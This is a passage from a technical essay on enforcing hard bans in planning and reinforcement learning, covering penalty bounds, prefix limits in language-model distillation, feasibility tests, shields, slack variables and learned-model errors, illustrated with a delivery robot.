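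This arrangement is possible in pymdp because its agent accepts a list of policies from the user, so a designer can delete the forbidden ones first. The designer has to repeat this as the agent's situation changes, since a sequence of moves that is safe in one room may lead to the stairs in another. The package also accepts an array of zeros and ones over states, called H, which one notebook describes as "constraints". In the grid-world example, H contains a 1 for the goal square, so it marks a target and doesn't forbid the other squares.

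The test in step 3 is only as exact as the predictions. When pymdp computes average probabilities from the counts of a learned model, it first raises any count of zero to machine epsilon. If a transition model goes through this step, every transition the agent has never seen has a tiny positive probability, and a strict test would delete every policy. The designer then needs a tolerance such as 10^-12, which is in effect a chance constraint with a very small ε. The tolerance must be larger than the total probability that this step adds to the forbidden states, and much smaller than any risk that matters.

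### Penalties that stand for infinity in training

In reinforcement learning, the usual stand-in for minus infinity is a large penalty, −n. This works best if the agent can tell how close it is to breaking the constraint. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, describe how Sauté RL, a method that Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, provides this information. It adds a variable z, the remaining safety budget, to the state. The budget starts at d, and each step's cost reduces it:

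z_0 = d, and z_(t+1) = z_t − c(s_t)

The agent receives the ordinary reward while z is at least zero, and −n once z is negative. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn the policy without adjusting a Lagrange multiplier.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, track the cost accumulated so far, which gives the agent the same information. Their example is an electric car that must not run out of charge before it reaches a charging station. At the same junction, a car with 30 km of charge left and one with 5 km may need to turn different ways, and a policy based only on the car's position can't distinguish between them.

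Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward instead of replacing it. A trajectory within the limit keeps its full reward, while one that exceeds the limit loses λ times its total cost. They divide the penalty at step t by δ^t, which cancels the discounting, so a late violation is penalized as much as an early one.

Their Theorem 3.2 covers the infinite penalty, λ = ∞. In this case, any policy that solves the penalised problem also solves the worst-case problem, where every trajectory the policy can produce must stay within the limit, which is the almost-sure constraint again. The theorem assumes that at least one policy meets the limit.

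A finite penalty guarantees less. Let V_free be the best average reward without the constraint and V_safe the best with it, and suppose that each violation costs n. The best penalised policy must score at least V_safe, because a safe policy pays no penalty. Its average reward can't exceed V_free. The penalty it pays on average is therefore at most the difference, which gives

P(violation) ≤ (V_free − V_safe)/n

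For the delivery robot, the difference is 1.388. A penalty of 20 guarantees only that the best policy causes a fall on no more than 6.9% of trips, which allows a short route with a 1% risk. At n = 138.9, the bound falls to 1% and the robot is indifferent between the routes.

Jiang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a penalty that doesn't depend on the size of the cost. In their Theorem 3.7, the solution for any λ is also the best policy under some chance constraint, whose ε shrinks to zero as λ grows. So a designer who trains with −n is solving a chance-constrained problem without choosing ε. The paper's thresholds for a penalty proportional to cost don't help with an absolute ban, because the formulas divide by quantities that are zero when the budget is zero.

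### What large penalties do to learning

It might seem sensible to make n enormous. This causes no difficulty for a planner that computes averages exactly, but a learner has to estimate them from samples. If the robot falls on 1% of trips, the penalty adds a standard deviation of about 0.1 × n to the return of a single trip. The number of trips it needs for an estimate of a given accuracy grows with the square of n:

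| Penalty n | Standard deviation from falls | Trips needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | about 400 |
| 139 | 14 | about 19,000 |
| 10,000 | 995 | about 99 million |

The same noise enters the policy gradient, an estimate of how small changes to the policy's parameters affect the return. The standard estimator multiplies each action's contribution by the reward that follows it, so a single fall can outweigh thousands of ordinary trips.

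Large penalties can also make a robot too cautious while it explores. Suppose the long route is safe if the robot follows it properly, but random exploratory moves cause a fall on one long trip in 500. The robot can also refuse a delivery, for a reward of −5. With n = 1,000, the long route's average return during training is −3.6, so the robot learns to deliver. With n = 10,000, the average is −21.6, so the robot learns to refuse every delivery, even though it could deliver safely by following the long route properly.

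Jiang and colleagues deal with excessive caution by lowering the penalty during training. If none of the recent episodes exceeded the limit, their algorithm multiplies λ by 0.95, down to a minimum that the designer sets. Otherwise it leaves λ unchanged. They use this rule for limits on expected cost, where some violations are acceptable.

This rule would be a poor way to enforce a ban. Suppose the short route has a risk of one in a thousand, which requires a penalty of 1,387, and training starts with λ = 2,000. The robot keeps to the long route and doesn't fall, so λ drops after every check. After the eighth reduction it is 1,327, and the short route becomes the better choice. Falls can then stop λ from dropping further, but the rule never raises it again, so the minimum λ has to be high enough to enforce the ban by itself.

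### A limit on every prefix of an answer

Zimmer and colleagues apply a penalty of this kind to language models. They train a small model, the student, to solve problems with help from a larger one, the teacher. One common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the student can learn to reach correct answers by bad reasoning.

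One of their questions asks for the combined length of four 45-inch remoras as a percentage of a 300-foot whale's length. The remoras measure 15 feet in total, so the answer is 5%. The student trained with GRPO wrongly added the remoras' length to the whale's, divided 15 by 315 to get 4.76%, and rounded the result to 5.

To discourage such answers, the researchers limit how far the student's text may depart from what the teacher would write. The cost of each token (a word or part of a word) is the negative log of the probability that the teacher gives it. The limit applies to the average cost of every prefix, meaning every opening stretch of the answer:

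(cost of token 1 + … + cost of token T)/T ≤ d, for every length T

With d = −ln(1/4) ≈ 1.386, the teacher's probabilities must have a geometric mean of at least 25% over every prefix. An answer that breaks this limit gets −n in place of its reward.

Zimmer and colleagues considered three other limits. A limit on total cost would penalise answers for being long. A limit on each token would reject harmless formatting, such as unusual spacing, because the teacher may give it a low probability. A limit on the average over a moving window would let an answer recover from a violation by continuing with predictable text. Under the prefix limit, later text cannot undo a violation, because the offending prefix remains part of the answer.

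This property removes the need for an explicit budget variable. The student's state is the whole text so far, which determines the accumulated cost. Sauté RL would have to give the student its remaining budget at every token, which would mean running the teacher whenever anyone used the student. The prefix limit requires the teacher only in training. The student still has to learn to estimate the cost from the text, because it can't look up the teacher's probabilities.

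The limit in *The Weakest Link* is looser than the title suggests. It stops later text from making up for a bad token, but earlier text can still do so. According to the paper's proof, token k can have a negative log probability of up to k × d under the teacher if the teacher gave every earlier token a probability of 1. With d = 1.386, this allows up to 138.6 for the hundredth token, or a teacher probability of about 10^-60. A very unlikely step late in a predictable answer can therefore pass.

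### The guarantee for an infinite penalty

By Theorem 3.3 in Zimmer and colleagues, the best achievable value never rises as n grows, and it converges. By the same theorem, if the problem with an infinite penalty has an optimal policy with a finite value, that policy satisfies the prefix limit with probability one. As with the ban under the expected-log objective, this holds because any positive chance of breaking the prefix limit would make the policy's value minus infinity.

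The finite-value condition holds if some policy always meets the limit and has a finite average reward. The average reward is always finite here because rewards lie between 0 and 1. If d is too small for any policy to always meet the limit, every policy has a value of minus infinity and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The condition is harder to meet for a neural network than for an ideal policy. With d = −ln(1/4), a language model breaks the limit immediately if its first token is one the teacher gives less than 25% probability. Because the model normally gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability, it always has some chance of a violation, and its value goes to minus infinity as n grows. The theorem describes the best conceivable policy, which can give those tokens a probability of exactly zero, rather than the network the researchers trained.

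The experiments used n = 20. A correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one earned 0, so V_free − V_safe was at most 1. By the bound above, even the best policy for this penalty could break the limit in up to 5% of its answers.

### Why a price on total cost is not equivalent

A softer approach subtracts λ times the total cost from the reward. Zimmer and colleagues prove that in some problems no constant λ gives the same policy as the prefix limit. Their example has two possible answers, each with two steps, and a limit of d = 1.

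| | Reward | Cost of step 1 | Cost of step 2 | Highest prefix average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer with a bad first step | 1 + ε | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The second answer breaks the limit after one step, so the constrained problem selects the faithful answer. (The printed proof gives the second answer's highest average cost as 3, but the proof's own costs make it 2. The argument holds with either value.) Both answers have a total cost of 2, so the soft objective gives the faithful answer 1 − 2λ and the second answer 1 + ε − 2λ, where ε is a small positive reward, not a probability. The second answer therefore scores ε higher for every λ.

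This is consistent with the earlier result that a large enough finite penalty can reproduce a ban, because that penalty applied to the forbidden event itself. In the example above, a penalty of more than ε for breaking the prefix limit would also select the faithful answer. The soft objective fails because it penalizes total cost, which is the same whether the cost comes early or late. A designer who replaces a ban with a penalty should therefore penalize the violation itself, not a quantity that tends to rise with it.

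### Reducing the noise from the penalty

To make training more stable, Zimmer and colleagues split the policy gradient into one part for the immediate reward of the next token and another for everything that follows. A single run of the teacher gives the probability of every possible next token, so the program can check which would break the limit. It then computes the average immediate penalty exactly instead of estimating it from the one token the student chose.

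They prove that this never increases the variance of the immediate part. The other part still depends on sampled text and includes the penalty for later violations, so a large n still adds noise.

Anyone who implements the method should check the index in the printed reward formula, which tests only the tokens before the current one. With that test, every choice of next token would get the same penalty, so the exact average would not push the student toward permitted tokens. The surrounding text describes a penalty at the moment of the violation, which requires the test to include the current token.

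GRPO adds another difficulty because it usually divides each answer's score by the spread of scores in its group. After this division, a correct answer in a group of four correct and four incorrect answers scores 2 units more than an incorrect one. If one of the incorrect answers breaks the limit and receives −20, the gap between the correct answers and the other three incorrect ones shrinks to 0.15. With a penalty of 1,000, it would be 0.003. If all eight answers break the limit, they all get the same score, and the student learns nothing from the group, whatever the value of n.

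### Results in training and at test

The researchers trained students from two model families, Qwen and Llama, on mathematics problems. The next table shows the Qwen student's results on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level word problems. The third column shows the share of answers that satisfied the prefix limit at d = −ln(1/2), the threshold the researchers used to score every method. The last column shows the share of answers that were correct and in which another language model found no reasoning errors.

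| Training method | Correct answers | Limit satisfied | Correct with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 76.24% | 1.00% | 64.36% |
| Soft penalty, λ = 0.001 | 74.08% | 0.00% | 64.02% |
| Soft penalty, λ = 0.01 | 70.68% | 83.80% | 61.04% |
| Soft penalty, λ = 0.1 | 66.68% | 84.32% | 58.66% |
| Soft penalty, λ = 1 | 65.78% | 83.98% | 57.18% |
| Soft penalty, λ = 10 | 65.70% | 83.70% | 56.56% |
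| Hard limit, d = −ln(1/4) | 76.14% | 83.88% | 65.82% |
| Hard limit, d = −ln(1/2) | 72.96% | 60.44% | 63.06% |
| Hard limit, d = −ln(3/4) | 67.40% | 86.30% | 58.96% |

With d = −ln(1/4), the hard limit matched the accuracy of GRPO alone and satisfied the constraint about as often as the stronger soft penalties, which reduced accuracy by 5 to 11 points. The strictest limit also reduced accuracy. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that a small student forced to imitate its teacher too closely can't find simpler solutions that it can carry out.

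The Llama results are less favourable. The hard limit with d = −ln(1/4) gave the most correct answers, 20.54%, but satisfied the constraint only 56.94% of the time. Four of the five soft penalties satisfied it more often, between 59.58% and 67.76% of the time. The hard limit also had little or no advantage on 500 programming problems. It produced correct and soundly reasoned programs for 34.2% of them, one problem more than the best soft penalty, which managed 34.0%. The soft penalty passed more of the tests, 50.4% against 45.6%.

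A more serious problem for anyone who needs a ban is that students broke the limit more often after training. During training, the students with a hard limit satisfied it in nearly 100% of answers. On test questions, the figure fell to roughly 80% for the Qwen students with d = −ln(1/4), and lower for Llama. The researchers attribute the drop to differences between the training and test questions. Some of it may come from the scoring, because these students trained under a looser limit than the test's. But students trained at exactly the test's threshold satisfied it in only 86.58%, 62.58% and 60.44% of answers in the three experiments.

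The limit is also an imperfect substitute for the real goal of sound reasoning. Across 60,000 answers, the rank correlation between the worst prefix average and sound, correct reasoning was only 0.23. Of the quarter of answers that departed furthest from the teacher at some point, 30.1% were still correct and soundly reasoned. Even perfect compliance with the limit would have allowed many bad answers, since 40.4% of the quarter that stayed closest to the teacher were wrong or unsoundly reasoned.

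Once training ends, nothing checks the student's text against the limit. This is reasonable, since running the teacher for every answer would defeat the purpose of training a smaller model. But checking the delivery robot's planned route against a list of forbidden states takes very little computation, so the designer can train the robot with a finite penalty and still apply the mask to every plan before it moves.

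## Checking that an allowed plan exists

A planner that deletes every policy with some chance of a forbidden outcome may have no policies left. Suppose the floors in the delivery robot's building are wet from cleaning. The short route now leads to a fall 5% of the time and a fast delivery otherwise, while the long route leads to a fall 1% of the time and a late delivery otherwise. A ban on falls is then infeasible because it rules out both routes. Whether inference fails in this case depends on the objective and the software.

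### What each objective returns

Both routes score minus infinity under the expected-log objective and have infinite risk under the risk term. The softmax then divides exp(−∞), which is zero, by a sum of zeros, so the probabilities are undefined. As before, infinite scores also can't show which route is less dangerous. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives the example of climbers planning an ascent of Everest, where every route carries some risk of a fatal accident.

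Software usually turns 0/0 into NaN. *Safe Softmax*, a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, shows that the softmax of a column of three minus infinities is three NaNs. PyTorch's developers discussed this problem for attention, a neural-network operation that uses a softmax to weight its inputs. According to the note on a code change, *Add a private _safe_softmax (#131060)*, they could return either equal weights or NaNs when every input was masked. They chose NaNs, partly because this was easier to implement and partly because users can remove the NaNs afterwards.

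NaNs are also a better result than equal weights for a planner, because equal weights would make the robot choose a forbidden route at random. But the program has to stop when it finds a NaN. If it continues and picks the most probable action with NumPy's `argmax`, as is common in Python, the robot will take the first action in the list, because `argmax` returns the position of the first NaN.

If a program gives every banned policy the same large negative score instead of minus infinity, it weights those policies equally. A floor inside the logarithm produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on the floor. With a floor of 10^-16, the short route has a risk of 1.86 and the long route 1.91, so the robot slightly prefers the short route, even though it has five times as many falls. With the smallest ordinary double-precision number as the floor, the risks are 35.4 and 8.6, and the robot almost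 always takes the long route.

Exact conditioning divides by a normalising constant. This constant is the probability of an acceptable outcome, averaged over the prior on routes. With even odds on the two routes, the constant is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.479. It is zero only if every path under every policy in the prior ends in a forbidden outcome. Otherwise, inference returns ordinary-looking probabilities for plans that rely on luck, even if 99.9% of trips on every route end in a fall.

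| Method | Probability of the short route |
|---|---|
| Expected-log objective or risk term, true zero | NaN |
| Same large negative score for every banned policy | 0.50 |
| Risk term, floor of 10^-16 | 0.51 |
| Risk term, floor of 2.2 × 10^-308 | about 2 × 10^-12 |
| Exact conditioning | 0.79 |
| CMDP with a budget of 0, solved as a linear programme | None: the solver reports infeasibility |

Only the linear programme identifies the problem. The primal-dual method for the same CMDP would raise its multiplier forever.

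The normalising constant can't replace a feasibility test, because it lies between 0 and 1 both when every route is risky and when a safe route exists alongside a risky one. It can also round to zero when its true value is positive. If a plan has a hundred steps and each has a one in ten thousand chance of staying acceptable, the product is 10^-400, which double precision rounds to zero. Adding natural logarithms instead gives about −921, which double precision can store.

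### Working backwards from the permitted endings

The designer can check for a safe policy before any scoring takes place. For a plan of T steps, the test works as follows:

1. List the allowed states in which the plan may finish. Call this list K_T.
2. Go through the allowed states at step T − 1. Keep a state if at least one action leads with certainty to states in K_T, and record every action that does. The kept states form K_(T−1).
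3. Repeat for each earlier step, always comparing with the list just made, until K_0 is complete.
4. If K_0 contains the current state, a safe policy exists, and the recorded actions carry it out. If not, the constraints are infeasible.

An action leads with certainty to a list if every next state with a probability above zero is on it.

For example, a robot at a starting point can move to a ledge or into a corridor. From the ledge, its only action reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and drops it into a hole with probability 0.1. From the corridor, its only action always reaches the goal. The robot stays in the goal or the hole once it gets there. With two steps and the goal as the only permitted ending, the lists are:

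- K_2: goal
- K_1: goal and corridor
- K_0: goal, corridor and start

The ledge never qualifies because its only action might lead to the hole. The start qualifies because of the corridor, so a safe policy exists.

If we close the corridor and remove it from the model, K_2, K_1 and K_0 all contain only the goal. The start isn't in K_0, so the test shows that the constraints are infeasible.

Exact conditioning on the same model still returns a plan. The only acceptable path runs from the start over the ledge to the goal and has probability 0.9. The normalising constant is also 0.9, so the posterior gives the ledge probability 1. The plan always succeeds in the posterior, although its actual probability of success is 0.9. An active inference agent with a true zero on the hole would get NaN, even though it has only one policy to choose from.

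The test doesn't use the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, because the set of safe starting points depends only on which transitions are possible (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020, *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*). The designer needs to know only whether a fall from the ledge can happen, not how likely it is. The drawback is that a learned model that gives every transition a nonzero probability will fail the test everywhere.

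The test looks for a policy that can react to the state. Such a policy may be safe even when every fixed sequence of actions carries some risk, as with the wet landing, so the designer has to run the test on the kind of plan the agent can use.

The test can also be too strict about reaching the goal. For example, a robot may face a door that opens with probability 0.9 on each try, and it can keep trying. No finite number of tries guarantees success, so the test fails for every T if the goal is the only permitted ending. But the robot eventually gets through with probability one. Junges and colleagues count this as success because the path on which the door never opens has probability zero. Adding "waiting outside the door" to the permitted endings makes the test pass.

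### Plans without a deadline

If the ban has no final step, the designer can start with all the states and delete the bad ones. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) uses a suitable rule, in which deleting a state also disables every action that has a positive probability of reaching it.

For a plain ban, the check deletes the forbidden states, then repeatedly deletes any state whose actions can all lead to a deleted state, until nothing changes. With the corridor closed, the ledge's only action can lead to the hole, so the check deletes the ledge after the hole, and then the start. A model with n states needs at most n rounds, because each round except the last deletes at least one state. The remaining states are those from which the robot can avoid the forbidden states forever, and they are the counterpart of the viability kernel for random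 systems.

If the robot may wait at the start, the start survives too. Waiting there forever is safe but never delivers the parcel. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) therefore requires a region to be "productive", meaning that from everywhere in it some path leads to the goal without leaving the region.

The surviving actions also form an action mask, which Junges and colleagues call a shield. It blocks any action that might lead out of the safe region. In the original example, the shield blocks the step onto the ledge, whereas a check for the hole alone would block nothing until the robot was on the ledge, where its only move is into the hole.

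### When the agent can't see its state

If the agent doesn't know which state it is in, a state-by-state test can pass even when no safe plan exists. Imagine two landings that look the same, one with stairs on the left and the other with stairs on the right. The robot must turn left or right. Each landing passes the test, because turning away from the stairs is safe. But if the robot doesn't know which landing it is on, either turn could take it down the stairs, so it has no safe plan.

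The test therefore has to run on sets of states the robot might be in. An action is safe for a set only if it is safe for every state in it. Junges and colleagues show that the probabilities within a set don't matter, so a one-in-a-million chance of being on the second landing counts as much as an even chance.

The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states that look alike, so thirty such states already form more than a billion sets. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case any algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the size of the model. Junges and colleagues speed up the search with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. They report that their method handles models with billions of sets. Any region it finds is safe, but the fast version can overlook safe sets, so its failure to find a plan doesn't prove that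 none exists.

*Revelations* (2024) proves for finite models with hidden states that if policies can bring the probability of staying safe arbitrarily close to one, some policy achieves exactly one. So if a complete test finds no perfectly safe policy, we also know that every policy has at least some fixed positive risk. The same isn't true of reaching a goal, where policies may get arbitrarily close to probability one without any of them achieving it.

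Zhitnikov and Indelman build a feasibility check into the planner. For a limit with ε = 0, their algorithm starts with no chosen action and a value of minus infinity. It samples observations that might follow each action and drops the action as soon as one of them leads to a belief that isn't safe enough. If it drops every action, it returns "Null" and minus infinity. The algorithm includes that minus infinity when it averages the value of any earlier action that could lead to this point, so it never selects that earlier action. Here minus infinity signals that no plan exists, and the program never passes it to a softmax.

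This check covers only the observations that the planner samples. If the planner takes ten samples per action, it misses an observation that has a 1% chance about 90% of the time.

### Why a set of bans becomes infeasible

Two bans can contradict each other even if each is reasonable by itself. On a dry floor, the delivery robot can satisfy a ban on falls by taking the long route, or a ban on late arrivals by taking the short one. It can't satisfy both, because the long route always makes it late and the short one has a 1% risk of a fall.

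When the list of bans is long, the designer can find a conflict by removing one ban at a time and repeating the test. If the remaining bans are still infeasible, the designer leaves that ban out; otherwise, the designer puts it back. After one pass through the list, the remaining bans form a conflict that lifting any one of them would resolve, though the full list may contain other conflicts.

Dead ends beyond the planning horizon cause a second kind of failure. Massiani and colleagues warn that a controller that only avoids failure states one step at a time may eventually be unable to avoid them. For example, the robot might enter a one-way ramp that ends in a fall on the sixth move. A planner that looks four moves ahead does not detect the fall from the entrance. After two moves, the fall is within its horizon, and every policy scores minus infinity. The deletion test would have ruled out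 the ramp before the robot entered it.

In model predictive control, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Designers typically require each plan to end in a set of states that the system can stay in forever. If an allowed plan exists now, one will then exist at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) points out that engineers may know this set only approximately. A plan can then end in a state that looks safe but has no safe continuation, so recursive feasibility is no longer guaranteed.

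### A sensor that can always raise a false alarm

If every state can produce an observation, no policy can satisfy a zero prior probability on that observation. Suppose the noisy tilt alarm from the earlier example goes off 95% of the time when the robot has fallen and 0.1% of the time when it is upright. With P*(alarm) = 0, every policy has infinite risk.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, identify a related restriction on preferences. They consider agents that have preferences over both states and observations. If the agent's model of its sensors also links the two sets of preferences, then

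C_o = A C_s

Here C_s lists the preference probabilities of the states, and C_o lists those of the observations. Each column of the likelihood mapping A gives the probability of each observation in one state. The designer can choose C_s freely, but C_o must then be the average of the columns of A, weighted by C_s.

Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations. The columns of A are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the designer wants observation preferences of (0.8, 0.2). Solving for the state preferences gives (2, −1), which can't be probabilities. Rescaling doesn't help, because this is the only solution. With these sensors, the first observation's preference has to lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

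For the tilt alarm, the same rule requires P*(alarm) to lie between 0.001 and 0.95, so a preference of zero is incompatible with the sensor. In general, an observation can have a preference of zero only if some state never produces it, and every state that can produce it must then have a preference of zero too.

Champion and colleagues limit the claim to agents that need both kinds of preferences. A standard planner can use either kind alone, so software may accept P*(alarm) = 0 without reporting an error, even though every score is then infinite. If each state always produces its own distinct observation, any preferences are compatible.

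One solution is to assign zero prior probability to the fallen state. The formula then gives P*(alarm) = 0.001, which is how often a robot that never falls will hear the alarm. But the planner must score the states, because scoring only the observations removes the ban. On the short route with its original 1% chance of a fall, the chance of an alarm is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0105. The route's risk is about 0.015 over observations but infinite over states.

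Champion and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, expected free energy is never lower with risk over states than with risk over observations. They leave open whether the choice affects behaviour. It can when a state has zero prior probability, because risk over states then rules out the short route, while risk over observations hardly penalizes it.

Some designers can't write preferences over states because a neural network learned the states and nobody knows what they mean. They could instead use a chance constraint that limits the probability of an alarm to slightly more than the false-alarm rate. A limit of 0.002 would allow a fall probability of up to about 0.00105. This approach depends on knowing the false-alarm rate accurately.

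### Falling back on a safe action

The robot still has to do something when no allowed plan exists, so the designer can specify a fallback in advance, such as stopping and calling for help. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) notes that a controller with hard constraints can't provide a control input when its optimization problem is infeasible, so it needs an auxiliary controller.

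A fallback keeps the ban but leaves the task undone. With the corridor closed, the robot waits at the start and the parcel doesn't arrive.

The fallback also has to be safe wherever the robot might need it. A robot can stop safely at the start, but stopping doesn't help halfway through a fall, and a drone that cuts its motors drops to the ground. The designer should therefore add the fallback's end state to the permitted endings in the feasibility test. The test then keeps only states from which the robot can safely finish the task or reach the fallback's end state.

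### Paying for violations with slack variables

Slack variables let a controller break a constraint by as little as possible. Suppose a drone must stay above a height of 1, but a downdraft is so strong that full thrust would leave it at 0.8. The hard constraint has no solution. With a slack variable s, the problem becomes

minimise cost + μs, subject to height ≥ 1 − s and s ≥ 0

This always has a solution because s can be as large as necessary. Here the smallest possible s is 0.2, which corresponds to full thrust.

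A large enough μ also enforces the constraint whenever it can be met. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) proves that, with such a μ, its controller's slack is zero whenever the original problem is feasible. The threshold for μ is the largest Lagrange multiplier, as it is for P3O's penalty factor. Designers choose large values because they don't know this threshold, according to *A recursively feasible and convergent Sequential Convex Programming procedure* (2018).

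The penalty has to be linear for this to work. Suppose each unit of height the drone gives up saves energy worth 3. With a linear penalty, any μ above 3 prevents avoidable violations. With a quadratic penalty of qs², the best slack is 3/(2q) if the drone can choose its height freely. This shrinks as q grows but never reaches zero, because the penalty for a small enough violation is always less than the energy saved.

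Very large penalties have their own problems. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) says that a large quadratic penalty can make existing soft-constrained controllers less stable. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a large linear term can also do harm.

Even if other constraints are softened, an unexpected disturbance can make the problem infeasible when the requirement on the last state stays hard, according to the 2022 framework paper. Softening that requirement too keeps the controller running, but *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control* warns that this doesn't guarantee safety or later feasibility, because the system may leave the safe set and fail afterwards.

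Physical limits should stay hard even when other constraints are softened, because a motor can't exceed its maximum thrust whatever the penalty. *A probabilistic validation approach for penalty function design* (2020) softens constraints because unbounded noise rules out an absolute guarantee of feasibility, but it still imposes a hard limit on the first control input, which the controller is about to apply.

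Adding slack guarantees that a plan exists, but it no longer strictly forbids the outcome. Slack works best for quantities such as height or temperature, where a smaller violation does less harm. It is less suited to preventing a fall down the stairs, which either happens or doesn't. The designer could apply the slack to the probability of a fall, but μ would then be an ordinary penalty per fall, with all the difficulties of choosing a Lagrange multiplier.

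### Minimising the chance of failure first

Kolobov and colleagues propose comparing policies first by their probability of reaching the goal and then, only to break ties, by the expected cost of the trips that succeed.

The calculation has two stages. Let M(s) be the highest probability with which any policy can reach the goal from state s. It is 1 at the goal and 0 in a dead end, and everywhere else

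M(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′)

The planner solves this equation and discards every action that doesn't attain the maximum. It then uses the remaining actions to find the cheapest successful trips, with the transition probabilities changed to

P(s′ | s, a) × M(s′)/M(s)

On the washed floors, any delivery counts as reaching the goal, so the short route succeeds with probability 0.95 and the long route with 0.99. The planner takes the long route, although it is slower. If a safe route existed, M would be 1 at the start, and the planner would choose the fastest policy that is certain to succeed. The same method therefore works whether or not the ban can be met with certainty.

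Exact conditioning on success gives these same changed transition probabilities. On the ledge, the chance of the hole becomes 0.1 × 0/0.9 = 0. This optimism is harmless here because the first stage has already discarded every action that lowers the chance of success, so the second stage only compares costs among policies that are equally likely to succeed.

The equation can have more than one solution when the robot is allowed to wait. If the robot can either wait at the start or step onto the ledge, the equation becomes M(start) = max(M(start), 0.9), which any value from 0.9 to 1 satisfies. A program that starts with M = 1 everywhere would stop at once and report that success is certain. Starting from 0 in every state except the goal gives the correct answer of 0.9. Kolobov and colleagues instead add a step that detects such loops, so their algorithm can start from any values.

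A large finite penalty can replace the two stages. Kolobov and colleagues prove that any failure penalty D above some threshold gives exactly the same best policies, which extends the earlier result about finite penalties to problems in which failure is unavoidable. They know of no principled way to choose D, but say that a suitable value is usually easy to guess. On 21 benchmark problems, D = 500 gave the right policies, and solving the penalised problems was at least ten times faster.

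Too small a penalty can give very different results. In one of their examples, a risky action costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time, while a safe action costs 3. With a dead-end penalty of D = 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the two actions tie and a planner could return either one.

Ranking plans first by their probability of success rules out accepting any extra risk to save time or other resources. The planner would choose a day-long route with a 1.000% risk over a one-minute route with a 1.001% risk. The designer also has to decide whether failing to deliver counts as a failure. If the first criterion is only the probability of a fall, the robot will stay at the start whenever waiting is allowed.

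### Relaxing the bans in a stated order

If there are several bans, the designer can rank them and give up the least important first. Model predictive control often uses a simple version with two ranks, hard and soft. For a longer list, the planner adds bans one at a time, starting with the most important, and runs the feasibility test after each addition. It keeps the new ban only if the whole set remains feasible, so a list of k bans takes k tests.

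Suppose the delivery robot's bans are, in order, no falls, no late arrivals and no noise after 10 p.m. On a dry floor, the robot can satisfy the ban on falls only by taking the long route. That route makes it late, so the planner drops the ban on late arrivals. It keeps the ban on noise if the robot can take the long route quietly. In that case, dropping bans from the bottom of the list until the rest were feasible would have removed the ban on noise unnecessarily.

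This method drops a lower-ranked ban completely, even if the conflict is tiny. Once the planner has dropped the ban on late arrivals, nothing stops the robot from arriving a day late. The designer can limit the damage by keeping a finite penalty for late arrivals, or by minimising their probability among the plans that satisfy the remaining bans.

The designer also has to rank the bans before a conflict arises. Zeros for falls, late arrivals and noise give all three the same log-preference, minus infinity, so the preference distribution contains no information about which ban to drop, and the ranking has to be stored separately. On the washed floors, even the ban on falls fails the test, so the planner would drop it and go on to the next ban. To prevent this, the designer can mark the ban on falls as one the planner may never drop, and have the robot stop and call for help instead.

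## Errors in the agent's model

The robot can stop and call for help only if it detects that every route fails the feasibility test. That test, the outcome mask and the risk term all use Q, the agent's own predictions. A zero in P* therefore forbids the policies that the agent predicts could end in a fall, which may differ from the policies that actually could end in one. So far, the delivery robot has known the chance of a fall on each route. If it has to learn these chances from experience, it can make two opposite mistakes, depending on how it turns counts into probabilities.

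### Smoothed estimates forbid every route

Many learning programs begin with a small imaginary count for every outcome, called a pseudo-count, so that an outcome doesn't get probability zero just because it hasn't happened yet. Suppose the robot starts with one pseudo-count each for arriving fast, arriving late and falling. It then makes 100 trips on the long route without a fall. Its estimate of the chance of a fall is

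1/(100 + 3) = 1/103, or about 0.0097

The estimated probability of a fall on the long route is above zero, so that route has infinite risk. The short route has a pseudo-count for falls too, so its risk is also infinite, and the softmax returns NaN. More experience doesn't help, because the estimate never reaches zero. After a million trips without a fall it is 1/1,000,003, and the KL divergence is still infinite.

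A more sophisticated statistical model has the same problem. Suppose the robot starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that the long route has no risk at all and that it has a 1% risk. After 299 trips without a fall, the first hypothesis has a probability of 95.3% and the second 4.7%. The predicted chance of a fall is 4.7% × 1%, or about 0.05%, which the ban treats the same as a chance of 50%.

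The designer can leave out the pseudo-count where the outcome is physically impossible, such as falling down stairs on a floor that has none. The zero then comes from the building plan instead of the data, so an error in the plan can make the zero wrong.

### Raw frequencies let danger through

Without pseudo-counts, the estimate is the number of falls divided by the number of trips. If a route has a 1% risk of a fall per trip, the chance of no falls in 20 trips is 0.99^20, or 82%. In that case the estimate is zero, so the ban has no effect on the route, and the robot prefers it for its speed.

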